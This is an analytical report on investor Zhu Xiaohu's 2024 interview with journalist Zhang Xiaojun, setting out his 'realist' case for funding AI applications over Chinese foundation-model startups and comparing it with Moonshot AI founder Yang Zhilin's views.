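# Zhu Xiaohu's 2024 interview with Zhang Xiaojun on a "realist" Chinese AIGC story

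## The interview and the people in it

In March 2024 Tencent News, one of China's large news services, published the journalist Zhang Xiaojun's interview with the venture investor Zhu Xiaohu. Zhu explained why he invested in companies that make AI products but not in the Chinese companies that train the large models those products run on. He told Zhang that he believed in "applications and those that can commercialise immediately". Other funds were backing several model developers at once, which Zhu attributed to a fear of missing out.

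Zhang's piece ran in Qianwang (潜望), a Tencent News column, under the headline 朱啸虎讲了一个中国现实主义AIGC故事, or "Zhu Xiaohu tells a Chinese realist AIGC story". AIGC stands for "AI-generated content", but in Chinese business talk in 2023 and 2024 it meant generative AI and the products built on it. The word "realist" stuck, and in the debate that followed, realism meant judging an AI company by the revenue it could earn soon, while idealism meant judging it by its progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The usual example of an idealist was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. Zhang interviewed Zhu again in February 2025 and in late 2025. This report quotes the 2024 interview from the English translation in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI*,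 and states the occasion of any remark Zhu made at another time.

### The investor and the interviewer

Zhu, who goes by Allen Zhu in English, is a managing partner of GSR Ventures (金沙江创投), a firm that invests in very young companies. His self-supplied speaker biography at the Milken Institute, *Allen Zhu*, lists a telecommunications degree from Shanghai Jiaotong University, a master's in international economics from Fudan, a period at the consultancy McKinsey and a company he co-founded, eBaoTech. He led the Series A rounds (usually a startup's first sizeable sale of shares to venture funds) in the ride-hailing company Didi and the food-delivery company Ele.me. He also backed Xiaohongshu, the lifestyle-sharing app known abroad as RedNote.

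He made those bets with small sums. DoNews' *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?", 2026) retells his account of the Didi deal, in which he invested because the founder, Cheng Wei, told him the company would turn a profit at 20,000 rides a day. In his telling, Didi burned through cash later because big companies entered the market. His first cheques to Ele.me and Xiaohongshu were $250,000 each. He would spend a little, see whether customers wanted the product and would pay for it, and only then decide whether to spend more. He hoped to do the same in AI, testing a product with one or two million yuan.

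Few model developers were available at that price. Liu Dawei, founder of the venture fund Capital O, said in early 2023 that a single deal for a large language model company needed "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Li Jingya's *Fear of missing what?*. An investor with Zhu's habits would have had trouble investing in such companies, whatever he thought of the technology.

His firm was closer to the model builders than the interview might suggest. Li Jingya also quoted Zhang Yutong, then at GSR Ventures (and not to be confused with the interviewer), who called large language models "definitely worth following" and spoke of a trillion-dollar market. According to DoNews, GSR held shares in Yang Zhilin's previous company, Recurrent AI (循环智能), but Zhu did not invest in Yang's Moonshot. He had talked with Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search company Sogou and later of the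 model company Baichuan, but let the talks drop. He had known Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery giant Meituan, for years, yet never went to discuss an investment in Wang's AI venture. He told Zhang Xiaojun that Yang and Wang Xiaochuan were "excellent technologists" who had not made clear to him how their companies would earn money.

By 2023 Zhu was also a public figure. In *Dialogue with Investors*, Huang (2023) told him that people called him an "internet celebrity investor". Zhu replied that the internet platforms he had backed were high-profile and that he had invested early. His opinions reached well beyond the founders who might want his money, which helps explain why a remark at a conference could start a national argument and why an interviewer would want a long conversation with him.

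Zhang Xiaojun is a business journalist who covers AI, big internet companies and venture capital in China, and the better-known people in these fields. She writes interviews for Tencent News and hosts a podcast, 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录 (roughly "Zhang Xiaojun's Business Interviews"), which began in April 2022 and had 161 episodes by late October 2026. According to the podcast's description on the directory Pod Engine, its conversations last two to seven hours, and Zhang has won 13 journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia each year from 2022 to 2024. Her guests have time to explain their whole view of their business, and they come back, as Zhu did to follow up on his 2024 remarks.

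### The Chinese model market in early 2024

A foundation model (大模型, "large model", in Chinese) is a large general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on which many products can run. A model startup is a young company whose main business is training its own foundation models. An application company takes a model someone else trained and builds a product on it for a particular use, such as answering calls or writing up a salesperson's day.

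Investors had been drawing this line since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Li Jingya found that almost all analysts divided the business into three layers, with foundation models at the bottom, user-facing applications at the top and a vaguely defined middle layer of companies that help others train models more efficiently. Most of them thought the bottom layer belonged to big technology companies because of its cost. By some estimates, one training run of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, had cost $1.4 million, and larger models cost more. In those first months, investors were flying around the country looking for a Chinese OpenAI, and Wang Huiwen had pledged $50 million of his own money to build one. But Li Jingya counted only eight completed fundraising deals so far in 2023, compared with 34 in 2022.

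By the end of May 2023, a government research institute had counted at least 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The Chinese press began writing about a "war of 100 models". In June 2023, TMTPost's *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* carried the complaint that the models Chinese companies had developed were similar and had got no further than the launch event. When Zhu spoke to Zhang, the number of models had passed 200, according to the South China Morning Post, and the government had approved a little over 40 models and related applications. The second figure includes products as well as models, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the gap was wide enough to make Zhu's question about customers reasonable.

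A handful of startups stood out. Osawa, in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, names six that developed their own general-purpose models: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. English-language writers call them the Six Tigers or the "six little dragons". They raised large sums. Osawa and Yang, in *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*, reported that 01.AI, founded in 2023 by the investor and former Google China president Kai-Fu Lee, raised funds that year at a valuation of $1 billion. Around the time of the interview, the media reported that Alibaba would lead a new funding round for MiniMax.

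Moonshot released its first model and its chatbot, Kimi, in October 2023. According to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, Kimi could take in 200,000 characters of text at once, enough for a whole book. It became a sudden hit in early 2024. Zhu was explaining why he had not invested in the model startups just as one of them seemed to have found an audience.

Investors in these companies need an exit, a way to turn their stakes into cash by selling them or by listing the company on a stock exchange. None of the six had listed yet, and one reason Zhu did not invest was that he could not see how their backers would get their money out.

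Others shared Zhu's doubts, including some people who were building models themselves. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, had complained that China had too many models and "too few AI-native applications based on those models". In November 2023 he said that a large language model was "akin to an operating system" and that developers would end up relying on a limited number of them (Fortune, 2023). His opinion was hardly neutral, since Baidu had released its own Ernie 4.0 the month before and stood to gain if others gave up. Kai-Fu Lee's warning is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he was running a model startup when he predicted a reckoning for unprofitable AI companies, in the same month as Zhu's interview (Fortune, 2024).

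A separate dispute was over whether models should be open or closed. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, while customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Li expected closed models to prevail as the technology advanced. At a forum in April 2024, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security company 360, called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense," according to Caixin Global's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open Source AI Models* (2024). Caixin lists Alibaba, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the startups ModelBest and 01.AI on the open side. Zhu was counting on good open models to keep appearing, so that small application companies could build on them without training their own or depending on a single supplier.

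The South China Morning Post added that Zhu's insistence on commercialisation had made it harder for Chinese founders to raise money, but its evidence only weakly supports this. It cites Lu Zhiwu, an AI professor at Renmin University who advised a startup called Metabrain AGI. In June 2023, Lu complained that investors were constantly asking him where the profit would come from and "how to beat Big Tech". He was talking about investors in general, nine months before the interview. His complaint does suggest that many of Zhu's fellow investors were asking the same questions well before Zhu became their spokesman.

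### The 2023 argument with Fu Sheng

Zhu had already had this argument once, in March 2023, when he said at a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT was so powerful that it was bad news for startups. According to Jiang's *Amid China's AI investment fever*, his reasoning was that the chatbot could do many of the things that existing AI startups sold, and do them better. Chinese media condensed this into the headline that ChatGPT was very unfriendly to startups and that founders should give up any fantasy of raising money for the next two or three years.

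He made the same point in English in an undated interview from the period, Huawei's *Small companies should embrace AI, says VC investor Allen Zhu*. ChatGPT was so strong, he said, that "the value you can add" to it was "very, very slim". Established companies such as Uber could add it to a service that already had users, but newcomers had no such service. He didn't doubt the technology itself. In the same interview he urged every company to adopt ChatGPT at once, warning that those that didn't would go out of business, and predicted that AI would soon do most white-collar work. He also described a company in GSR's portfolio that fired a personnel manager after ChatGPT learned in two days to answer the staff questions that the manager had handled.

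In June, Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the internet company Cheetah Mobile, replied by reposting a report of the speech on the social network WeChat. He wrote that half of Silicon Valley's startups had begun around ChatGPT, yet Chinese investors could still be this "fearlessly ignorant". The two men kept arguing in their WeChat feeds, and the business press covered the dispute. According to DoNews, Zhu held that startups had poor prospects in general-purpose models, while Fu thought Zhu was underrating the opportunities this wave of technology had created. Zhu then posted again, saying that people should not put blind faith in general-purpose models and that he had made more early investments in specialised AIGC companies than anyone else in China.

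Fu and Zhu were partly arguing about different companies. The Silicon Valley startups formed around ChatGPT, which Fu used as his example, were mostly application companies, and Zhu was claiming to be the country's busiest backer of those. But Zhu had helped cause the confusion by changing his target. In March he had warned newcomers that they could add very little to a strong model, which is a warning against building applications, and by June he was criticizing the startups that trained models.

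The two positions are consistent only given a distinction he explained to Huang in July, that AIGC favoured companies that already had a product and customers. Customer-management software might take two years to build from scratch, he said, but a company already selling it could add AIGC in two months. Among younger companies, he liked those that adapted open models to a single industry and already had paying customers. He expected several Chinese models to reach the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, by the first half of 2024, and thought this would be enough for most of what most software companies needed.

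Baichuan, StepFun, Moonshot and 01.AI all started during the months when the two were arguing about such companies. In July 2023 Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which later did more than any of the others to make Zhu less certain.

Fu continued the argument after the Tencent News interview. On 8 May 2024, when he and Zhu shared a stage at an investment conference, Fu told him that risk and reward in technology rise together. He said an investor focused on quick gains will miss a company like Toutiao, the news app on which ByteDance built its business. According to the Sina Technology report that Moomoo carried, Fu guessed that this thinking had led Zhu to pass on Toutiao.

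## Zhu's case for applications and against model startups

Fu treated Zhu's caution as a matter of temperament. Zhu also had an argument, which comes down to six claims about China's model startups:

1. They have neither a use case nor data of their own.
2. They are expensive from the first funding round.
3. Their technology is much alike, so a buyer has little reason to pay a high price for any one of them.
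4. Companies that come later can copy the leaders for a fraction of the cost.
5. Investors can see no profitable exit.
6. Other funds invest anyway, because they are afraid of missing out.

Zhu's six points come from more than one occasion. The South China Morning Post took the remark about fear of missing out directly from the March 2024 interview. The missing use cases and data, the high valuations and the similar technology appear in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *What Do Two AI Titans Say About AGI, Open‑Source Models*, which compares Zhu's interview with one with Yang Zhilin. The comparison opens with a note that the writer has checked both articles and improved "my answer". That looks like chatbot output, so the piece is probably a fair guide to Zhu's points but not to his wording. His blunter version, that these companies had no use case and no data and were "so expensive from the start",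 comes from DoNews, which gives no date.

Zhu's worry about exits goes back to his talks with Wang Xiaochuan, which he ended because he could not see how an investor would get out. In the 2024 interview he allowed that big companies might buy the model startups, though not for much. His claim about copying changed most. In 2024 he expected open models to catch up as technical progress slowed, and in September 2026 he gave figures for what it costs to follow a leader.

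### Use cases and data

A use case (场景) is a particular job that customers need done and might pay for, such as answering a shopper's questions. Baobao Algorithm Notes' article shows why data matter for that job. Real records of sales conversations are hard to get, so developers of shopping assistants wrote elaborate instructions for GPT-4 or made up conversations to train on. Their prototypes reached about 60% of the quality they wanted and then stopped improving. The article estimates that adapting a model to write code takes about a thousand example prompts, while a sales assistant needs tens of thousands.

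An online marketplace keeps records of those conversations. Neither a model startup nor a new application company has them, so the objection applies to both. It favours the companies Zhu had praised in 2023, which already had customers before they added AI.

Yang had an answer to this in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, where he argued that a user's history with a model is the best way to personalise it, and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) should disappear in the long run. If he is right, a model startup can begin without data and collect it from its users. But it has to keep those users long enough for their history to be useful, and Kimi was only five months old in March 2024.

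The complaint that models lacked a use case was fair for many of the 200 on the market, but it has not held up as a general claim. In *当AI必须展示其盈亏* ("When AI must show its profit and loss"), published in February, Sun (2026) compared the listing documents of MiniMax and Zhipu for the research firm Gartner and found two distinct routes to revenue, one led by applications and the other by infrastructure. Zhu's argument also depends on separating model startups from application companies, but some model startups were both because they earned their money from applications.

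### The advantage of coming late

In a September 2026 interview with Tencent News, Zhu gave his fullest explanation of why he thought the leaders were replaceable. He said that whoever goes first pays for all the mistakes, and those who follow can move faster and spend less. An American company might spend $500 million to $1 billion training a new model, and a Chinese one could catch up in two months for about 1% of that, which would be $5 million to $10 million. Once technology no longer separates the competitors, he argued, they compete as internet companies long have, over who controls the place where users start, who can win new users most easily and who holds users' past data.

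He was especially wary of companies that sell access to a model through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software call the model. Customers can switch suppliers easily, so a rival with an equally good model at a tenth or a twentieth of the price could take all of them overnight. In the long run he expected this business to earn gross margins of 10% to 20%, like a water or power company, and he did not think the leaders could keep margins of 60% or 70%.

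Zhu offered no breakdown of the 1%. Kai-Fu Lee gave a similar number after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, when he told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's operating costs might be only 2% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. But he was comparing the running costs of two very different companies, not estimating the cost of matching a particular model. Lee's own startup, 01.AI, is better evidence for Zhu's case. It had raised money to train models, but according to its account of the Bloomberg interview, it then "fully embraced" DeepSeek's models and sold businesses the tools to use them, such as web search, links to a company's own documents and software for building agents.

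In the same interview, though, Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would remain in China's large-model business. If $10 million were enough to catch up with the best, one would expect more companies to survive, unless margins are so thin that few can afford to stay.

A larger problem with the late-mover argument is that the Chinese model startups are themselves late movers. Cheap copying hurts OpenAI but seems to help Moonshot, unless the next company can copy Moonshot just as cheaply and is willing to sell at cost. Zhu evidently expected that, but he also told Tencent News that Zhipu and DeepSeek had been forced to raise their prices because they were short of computing power. A supplier that can't meet demand from its own customers can't quickly take on a rival's, so the price war he expected can't happen until computing power is plentiful.

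### What the entry price does to the return

All this matters to an investor because it affects the price at which he can eventually sell his shares. In one hypothetical case, an investor puts $250,000 into an application company valued at $5 million, counting the new money, and gets 5% of it. In another, he puts $10 million into a model startup valued at $1 billion and gets 1%. Both companies later raise more money by issuing new shares, which halves his stake in each.

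| | Application company | Model startup |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $250,000 | $10 million |
| Valuation at entry | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Stake at first | 5% | 1% |
| Stake after later rounds | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Company's sale price at which he breaks even | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Company's sale price at which he makes 20 times his money | $200 million | $40 billion |

If someone buys the application company for $200 million, the investor receives $5 million, or 20 times what he put in. The model startup has to double in value before he gets his money back.

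A high entry price means a company must reach a higher valuation to give the same return, but it doesn't show that the company will fail to reach it. A model startup that reaches $40 billion returns as much per dollar invested as the application company that reaches $200 million, and it earns the investor $190 million instead of $4.75 million. A large fund would care about that difference more than a small one would. Zhu's case therefore depends on the exit price he expected, which was low because he thought the startups were too similar for a big company to pay much for any of them. That reasoning applies to a sale but has little bearing on a stock-market listing, the exit that Zhipu and MiniMax later took.

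The same arithmetic suggests that funds that backed several model developers at once may have had a motive besides fear. Suppose a fund makes the $10 million investment in five of them. If four fail and the fifth reaches $10 billion, the fund's half a percent of that company is worth $50 million, which recovers everything it invested. Spreading the money is reasonable when there are a few possible winners and no way to tell them apart, provided one of them can get that big.

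Some investors held back. Li and Xiao's *Everybody's talking about LLM, but is anyone making sense?* reports that Lu Zhiwu, the professor who complained about questions on profit, had met more than 150 venture capitalists since the previous year and still found the meetings frustrating. Liu Dawei of Capital O, whom the South China Morning Post calls David Liu, thought such rigid criteria could become a burden, because investing in new technology takes "an open mind and belief in the technology". Zhu's remark about fear may well describe some of his competitors, but it has no bearing on whether the companies they invested in were any good.

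### Revenue first

In the 2024 interview, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes, Zhu judged AI companies only by their commercial success. He wanted startups to keep costs down and live on what they earned, because he thought the state of the economy left them little choice. He looked for founders with business sense who could manage a sales force. He also thought the United States led in the underlying technology while China had the advantage in applications and data, and he advised Chinese startups to establish themselves at home before selling abroad.

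Small first cheques, like those he wrote to Ele.me and Xiaohongshu, suit this approach because they test demand cheaply. DoNews objects that foundation models and humanoid robots need years of research before demand becomes clear, and by then the cheap shares may be gone.

His own investments in robots illustrate both his method and the objection to it. He paid 600,000 yuan for 0.3% of the robot maker 星海图 (Galaxea) and 3.2 million yuan for about 1.6% of another, 松延动力 (Noetix), valuing each company at roughly 200 million yuan. In March 2025 he said that GSR was selling its stakes in several such companies. He had asked their chief executives who the customers would be, and felt that the customers they described were imaginary. He asked who would spend more than 100,000 yuan on a robot to do these jobs. In September 2026 he said that he had left "a bit early", as investors had kept paying more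 for such companies although real orders were still thin.

Zhu was more positive about applications. At the Zhongguancun Forum in 2025, he said that many Chinese AI startups had reported revenue growth of more than 10% a week and 20% a month over the previous six months, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025). Those must be different companies, because 10% a week compounds to about 50% a month. Even 20% a month would multiply revenue almost nine times in a year. But the percentages mean little without the starting amounts, since a company with a handful of customers can grow by 20% by signing one more.

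At the forum, he singled out Recurrent AI, which sells software to businesses. GSR had a stake in the company, so his praise was not impartial. Hong Jing, the founder of Gaocheng Capital, responded that Chinese companies made up only 4% of the world's business-software startups worth more than $10 billion. An investor who buys cheaply into Chinese business software still needs someone to pay a good price for it later, and Hong's figure suggests that this has been rare.

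### What protects a "shell"

At the same forum, Zhu called AI applications "shell wrappers", thin layers of software around a model that someone else has trained. He said they "have no inherent moat", meaning nothing inherent that stops competitors from taking their customers. This was an awkward claim for an investor in applications. If model startups are a bad bet because others can copy them, these applications should be a worse one.

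Zhu said a startup has to build its protection "outside of AI itself". It can fit its product so closely into a customer's daily work that replacing it would mean retraining the staff. It can also sell a device that a rival would have to design and manufacture, or own intellectual property or specialised data that general models weren't trained on. Zhu also told founders to put more effort into editing content and delivering a finished product than into generating content. In an online post, he added that "dirty and labor-intensive work is the real moat".

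These are respectable barriers, but all take time to build and most take money. A startup that has operated for three months on two million yuan is unlikely to have any of them. Zhu's advice is therefore easier for a company with an existing business to follow, as it was in 2023.

By September 2025, Zhu had also found a weakness in using early revenue to judge startups. He said at a conference in Shanghai that people like to try new AI products, and will pay for the first month but stop in the second. Winning back a lost user can cost more than ten times as much, according to *User Loyalty Is Key for AI Startups to Win Investors* (Liu, 2025), and Zhu thought it almost impossible. He now considered retention, the share of users who stay, the most important factor in deciding whether to invest.

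For example, two hypothetical apps each sign up 1,000 new subscribers a month at $10 a month. Both take in $10,000 in the first month, so an investor who looks only at early revenue can't tell them apart. If all of the first app's subscribers leave after a month, its revenue will stay at $10,000 a month. If the second app keeps 90% of its subscribers each month, it will approach 10,000 subscribers and $100,000 a month.

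Zhu held up dull products as examples to follow. He called tools for taking minutes, such as Abridge and Plaud, the most successful commercial uses of AI in 2024, and noted that their technology was not especially complicated. But retention shows only that customers have stayed so far, not what would keep them if a competitor offered the same service for less.

A year later he seemed to have given up looking for a barrier. In the Tencent News interview of September 2026, the reporter paraphrases him as insisting that the application layer has none, and that speed, execution and the growth curve will separate the winners from the rest. This is compatible with what he had said in 2025 if he meant that a startup begins with no protection and must move fast until it has some.

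Anish Acharya, an American partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has described how that might happen. According to Li Jia, in *a16z合伙人深度访谈* ("In-depth interview with an a16z partner"), he argued that founders can't know in advance where their moat will be while models are changing so fast, so they should release products quickly and keep improving them, and the data and relationships they gather from users will become hard to copy. Acharya invests in consumer products, so he has an interest in this being true. His account supplies the step missing from Zhu's, but it applies equally well to Moonshot, since Yang was also counting on what Kimi would learn from its users. If speed and accumulated data can protect an application, Zhu's complaint that model startups begin without data is much weaker.

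Zhu also told Tencent News that AI agents for office work are one kind of application with very high barriers to entry, but that these barriers favour big companies over startups. The agents depend on a company's staff directory, chat history and stored documents, which are already in the workplace apps WeCom, Feishu and DingTalk. He expected the big companies behind those three apps to win, because no company would abandon its whole messaging system to get a better agent. His praise for Tencent's agent, WorkBuddy, is somewhat less persuasive because it appeared in a Tencent publication, but his point about switching applies equally to its rivals. By his reasoning, startups would have to choose one of the three platforms and "work for them" in specialised areas that the platform's owner could not or would not enter.

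He gave similar advice in March 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that he thought could become the next great source of users. According to DoNews, he suggested that startups find a small opening and grow along with it. The platform determines how much a startup in that position can earn. Zhu considered a platform successful if more than 100 partners could each make over 100 million yuan on it, and he told Tencent News that the biggest problem with China's platforms was that developers found it hard to make money.

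## The contrast with Yang Zhilin and the response in Chinese media

Zhang Xiaojun put Zhu's argument to Yang Zhilin before Zhu's own interview came out. In an interview that Tencent News published on 29 February 2024, she told Yang that Zhu invested only in applications and thought the hardest part of AIGC was product-market fit (PMF), finding a product that enough people want and will pay for. Zhu had said that if ten people could not find it, a hundred would not either, so there was no point in spending heavily on the problem. Yang replied that he was thinking about how AI would change the world over ten to twenty years, not trying to find PMF in the next year or two, and he called these "two different ways of thinking".

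Eight days earlier, the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) had published its own long interview with Yang, which ChinaTalk ran in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Yang gave most of his technical reasons in that interview and most of his answers to Zhu in the conversation with Zhang.

### Why Yang wanted to train models

Yang thought application companies were less safe than they looked. Before ChatGPT, a number of Chinese firms, some fairly large, sold customer-service and dialogue systems built from many specialised parts. General-purpose language models then did the whole job without those parts. Yang called this a "dimensionality reduction attack", after a weapon in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels that destroys the solar system by flattening space. He told Zhang that a founder who worked only on applications might be crushed within a year. He made an exception for products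 such as the image generator Midjourney, which were very useful from the start even if they had limited room to grow.

Zhu had made a similar diagnosis in March 2023, when he said that ChatGPT was bad news for startups. He concluded that a company should own the customers and use whatever model was available, while Yang thought it should own the model. Zhang suggested to Yang that an application company could quietly upgrade the model underneath its product. Yang answered that technology was the only new variable in this era, so the biggest applications would need the strongest technology. Yang's argument for owning the model holds only if the company with the strongest model refuses to rent it out or charges too much.

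His confidence rested on the scaling law, the observation that a model improves predictably as its makers add computing power, data and parameters. Yang looked for methods that could represent any kind of problem and would keep improving as they grew. He ruled out BERT, the most popular language-model design of 2019, because it could never write an article, however large it became. Models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) met his requirements. When Zhang asked how likely the scaling law was to fail, he said "about 0".

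He also had an answer to Zhu's complaint that the model startups were all alike. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said every company shared the same foundation, next-token prediction at scale, and OpenAI was ahead there because it had been investing for four or five years. Two harder problems remained: representing everything, including 3D space and all the files on a hard drive, in a single form, and getting models to improve without new human data. Companies that made progress on these could build products others could not. Zhang told him that the investor Li Guangmi also found China's model companies hard to tell apart, and Yang said they had spent 2023 getting the basics to run.

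Moonshot tried to stand out through long context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Yang described the history of the field as a history of longer contexts. An early method, word2vec, used about five words. Later networks used 20 and then several dozen, and the first transformers (the design behind today's chatbots) used several thousand. Kimi handled hundreds of thousands of characters. Yang compared context to a computer's memory and thought that a billion tokens would solve today's problems, but added that a longer context was of little use unless the model could also reason accurately over it.

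Kimi's users soon began uploading dozens of résumés and having it pick out the suitable candidates, a use Moonshot had not thought to test. Zhu wanted founders to know their use case before they spent much money, but this one emerged after the launch. Zhu was asking about payment, however, and people may like a use without being willing to pay for it.

### How far off AGI was

Yang expected both of the harder problems to be solved in two to three years, possibly sooner, and told Zhang there would be "some degree of AGI" within three. According to a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, Zhu thought AGI was probably at least five to ten years away and that funding research on it now was too risky. Zhu's timeline is less certain than Yang's, which comes from a transcript.

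The difference is less decisive than it looks, even though a venture fund usually has only about ten years to invest its money and return it. In that time, Moonshot's investors needed its models to keep improving enough to attract users and, eventually, someone to buy the shares. They did not need AGI to arrive. Yang argued that GPT-4 had made applications possible that GPT-3.5 could not support, and that each new generation would add more. Zhu expected progress to slow. This was their main factual disagreement, and much of their other disagreement followed from it. If progress slows, competitors catch up and the model startups look alike, but if it continues, an application built around today's model may soon be obsolete.

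In the English translation of the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang estimated that true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Moonshot had raised about 9 billion yuan, or roughly $1.3 billion, so the business would have to start paying for the research. Yang also told Zhang that he accepted the chance of failure. Zhu was investing other people's money and had to return it with a profit, so an investor in his position could have agreed with everything Yang said about the technology and still declined to invest.

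Zhang asked Yang about AI safety, but the subject does not appear to have come up in Zhu's interview, since it is not among the eleven topics on which Baobao Algorithm Notes compares the two men.

### Whether open models would catch up

Just after Google released its open model Gemma, Zhang asked Yang whether he could use open models. Yang said that they were behind closed ones and seemed unlikely to catch up. He said that anyone could contribute improvements to older open-source software, but a few organisations did most of the work on large models, and many outside contributions had never been tested with enough computing power to show that they helped. He said that talent and money would gather around closed models. He thought a company with the leading model had little reason to give it away, so open releases would come from companies that had fallen behind and wanted to disrupt the market.

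According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, Zhu forecast the opposite because he expected technical progress to slow and because open models had more developers working on them. He also thought Chinese developers preferred open models because they did not have to worry about being copied, presumably by a supplier that could see what they were building.

Yang partly accepted the first reason in another context. Zhang asked whether he was anxious that OpenAI had announced its video model, Sora, before any Chinese company had caught up with GPT-4. He said the gap might be shrinking, and agreed when she asked whether he meant that the technology improves steeply at first and then levels off. Such a slowdown would help open models catch up as well as Chinese ones. But Yang thought the field was still in its explosive phase. He told Overseas Unicorn that the leaders would keep a large advantage for five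 years, and that in 50 years AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity. Zhu later made almost the same comparison, with water and power companies, so the two men differed mainly over how soon this would happen.

They also needed different things from open models. Yang wanted to build the best model in the world, so an open model that was always a year behind was no use to him. Zhu needed only a model that was good enough for his companies' customers, and in 2023 he had thought that GPT-3.5 would do for most of them. Even if Yang was right that closed models would stay ahead, that gave Zhu no reason to invest in one. For Zhu to be wrong, customers would have to keep wanting abilities that only the newest closed models had.

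### Revenue, and China's advantage

Zhu judged whether a company was worth backing by its revenue, while Yang needed revenue to pay for the next model and wanted users as much as money. In the ChinaTalk translation, Yang argued that almost every successful internet product had come to depend on the scale of its user data, and that language models would too, once training larger models brought smaller gains. He therefore thought a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. He saw both the product and AGI as goals in themselves.

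Yang expected to charge for each completed task, as an outsourcing firm does, and to earn money from advertising. Other model companies sold to businesses because those sales were more certain, but Moonshot had aimed at consumers from the start. Yang told Zhang that having no users and no revenue was "definitely not okay". In November 2024 he said that his most important task was to keep Kimi's users coming back. Ten months later, Zhu named retention as his main test of an investment.

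Both men accepted that the United States was ahead in models. Zhu thought China's strengths lay in applications and data, and wanted startups to begin at home. Yang did not want to build a "Chinese OpenAI", because he thought no AGI company could survive for long in a single protected market. He expected Chinese and American models to end up with similar general abilities and to differ mostly as products. He thought China's best companies might lead in some areas after two or three more years of building up talent and infrastructure. He did not expect a chip shortage to be a major obstacle for the next year or two.

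Both also saw commercial sense as a Chinese strength. They disagreed about whether Chinese companies should treat the American lead in models as settled and build on American models, or try to catch up.

### Where the labels came from

Both labels come from Zhang Xiaojun's articles. In her introduction to the February interview, she described Yang's thinking as abstract and idealistic, and asked whether a young AI scientist could find room to survive in "pragmatic China". The headline of Zhu's interview then called his story "realist".

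Some of the vocabulary came from Yang himself, who had told Overseas Unicorn that he wanted Moonshot to combine "OpenAI's technology idealism" with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The idealist label reflected only the first half of that combination. When Zhang asked whether anyone had called him too much of a techno-idealist, Yang said that his company was also very down-to-earth and had done a lot besides talk.

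"Realist" doesn't describe Zhu's reasoning any better, because he relied on forecasts that nobody could check in March 2024: that progress would slow, that open models would catch up, and that big companies would pay little for the startups. The labels better describe when each man wanted to be judged, Zhu by the next year's sales and Yang by the next decade's technology.

They are least useful for people who did both jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, who shared some of Zhu's doubts, ran 01.AI and chaired the venture firm Sinovation Ventures, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*.

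### How others took the argument

Baobao Algorithm Notes compared the two interviews and added an analysis of AI shopping assistants that partly supports each man. The shortage of sales records supports Zhu's point about data, but the models were also poor at planning and multi-step reasoning, which they needed when a customer haggled over a price or wanted a dinner planned for a boss with dietary restrictions. A small application company can do little about that except wait for someone like Yang to train a better model.

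The article advises developers to choose work that current models already do well, such as writing code or summarising documents. That would suit an investor who wants revenue quickly. But it also leads founders towards the products most exposed to Yang's "attack", because a task that is easy for today's model will probably need no separate product once the next model comes out.

The South China Morning Post set Zhu's view against complaints that Lu Zhiwu and Liu Dawei had made in 2023. According to Li and Xiao, Liu objected that investors were applying a formula from the mobile-internet years that was "pretty much useless" for generative AI. Zhu had made his name in those years with Didi and Ele.me. Lu, who was developing models for images, audio and video, said investors kept asking why he was inventing something else when ChatGPT dealt only with text and everyone liked it. Their question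 looks rather short-sighted given that OpenAI announced Sora, its video model, eight months later.

But Lu's own story ended closer to Zhu's position. The software company iSoftStone eventually invested; its chairman had tested the model and already knew how he wanted to use it in his products. After many rejections, Lu accepted that business models and user experience mattered too, and by June 2023 he had a chatbot for individuals and a video-search product for businesses. In Li and Xiao's article, another investor, Liu Yisong of PLD Capital, opposed Zhu most firmly, saying that "applications are secondary" and that Chinese companies needed their own models.

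Zhu had also declined to back Baichuan, Wang Xiaochuan's startup. In September 2024, Wang still thought that at least one of the model startups would succeed despite competition from big companies. He also said that models needed clear uses to make money, and gave medical advice as his example, so by then he agreed with Zhu about what customers would want to see.

Wang Hua, co-chief executive of Sinovation Ventures, said later in 2024 that investors were growing nervous because so much money had gone into models while applications were slow to take off. In early September, seven model vendors had competed for a contract worth only 1.6 million yuan from Guosen Securities, and in some public tenders the highest bid was three times the lowest. That supports Zhu's view that the vendors had too little to set them apart. The slow growth of applications was less welcome for Zhu, because it was a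 problem for anyone who had invested in them.

### GSR's interest in Yang's companies

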